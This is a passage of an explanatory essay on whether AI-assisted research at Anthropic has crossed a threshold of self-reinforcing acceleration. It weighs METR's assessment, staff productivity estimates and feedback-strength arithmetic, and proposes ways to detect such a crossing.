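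The best evidence on speed comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. An acceleration can have causes other than AI improving AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes an acceleration in three of four measures to reasoning models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Anthropic might have caught up with its competitors or used an unusually large amount of compute on one model. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic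 acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

If training compute kept growing at its old pace, the extra progress must have come from better methods and data. If these used to supply about 40% of progress, as threefold growth in efficiency and fivefold growth in compute would imply, they would now have to be improving about three times as fast as before. By the formula for an outside source of neutrons, a threefold speed-up requires a feedback strength of only about two-thirds. METR's finding is therefore consistent with strong feedback still below the threshold, although it doesn't rule out a crossing.

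Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may overestimate the help they get. They may also be right about their own tasks, while the company as a whole speeds up less because it has to wait for experiments to finish.

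Even if accurate, the staff's estimates don't put Anthropic past the threshold of 15% per point. Their estimates rose from four to 12 times between April and October. If the models gained about 14 ECI points in that half-year, which is 1.9 times the earlier pace, productivity rose by 8% per point. This is close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, because productivity and capability have both grown much faster than before.

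Yet ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR saw no convincing evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would become significant bottlenecks to this acceleration within 12 months. METR added that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed some bottlenecks. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in this area.

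Among other things, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. METR takes no payment for its assessments, so it has less reason than Anthropic to overstate or understate progress.

Anthropic's safety rules contain a different threshold, meant as an early warning that AI is speeding up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has also crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its policy. A company can cross either threshold while its progress still depends on adding people and chips.

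### How to recognise a crossing

The clearest sign would be software doubling times that kept getting shorter while staff, spending and computing power stayed constant. Leading companies are unlikely to hold these constant, so researchers have to subtract the effect of growth in all three. They need to know how much each company spends on staff, experiments and running AI for research, and how quickly each amount is growing. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending on running AI for research, which is probably growing fastest.

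A company could measure the most uncertain link directly by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing what they achieve. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so if r is 1, teams with the newer model would have to achieve at least 15% more. The company should measure something like how much computation the teams' discoveries save, because lines of code and hours saved can rise without any more discoveries. It could also vary each team's computing power to show whether experiments are the bottleneck. An easier but weaker method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

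A contest like the NanoGPT speedrun can test whether AI gets past the easiest improvements. AI would have to find each 1% improvement for less than the $2,500 that people spend, and keep doing so as the remaining improvements became harder to find. To learn whether the acceleration was narrow or broad, researchers would also have to check for faster progress on work that can't be scored automatically, such as designing useful evaluations, where METR's first results were poor.

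It may still be hard to recognise when progress crosses the threshold. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. The change is also small just above the threshold. When r is 1.1 in the simple model, each doubling takes only 6% less time than the last. METR could not measure the speed-up nearly that precisely, even with extensive access to Anthropic's data.
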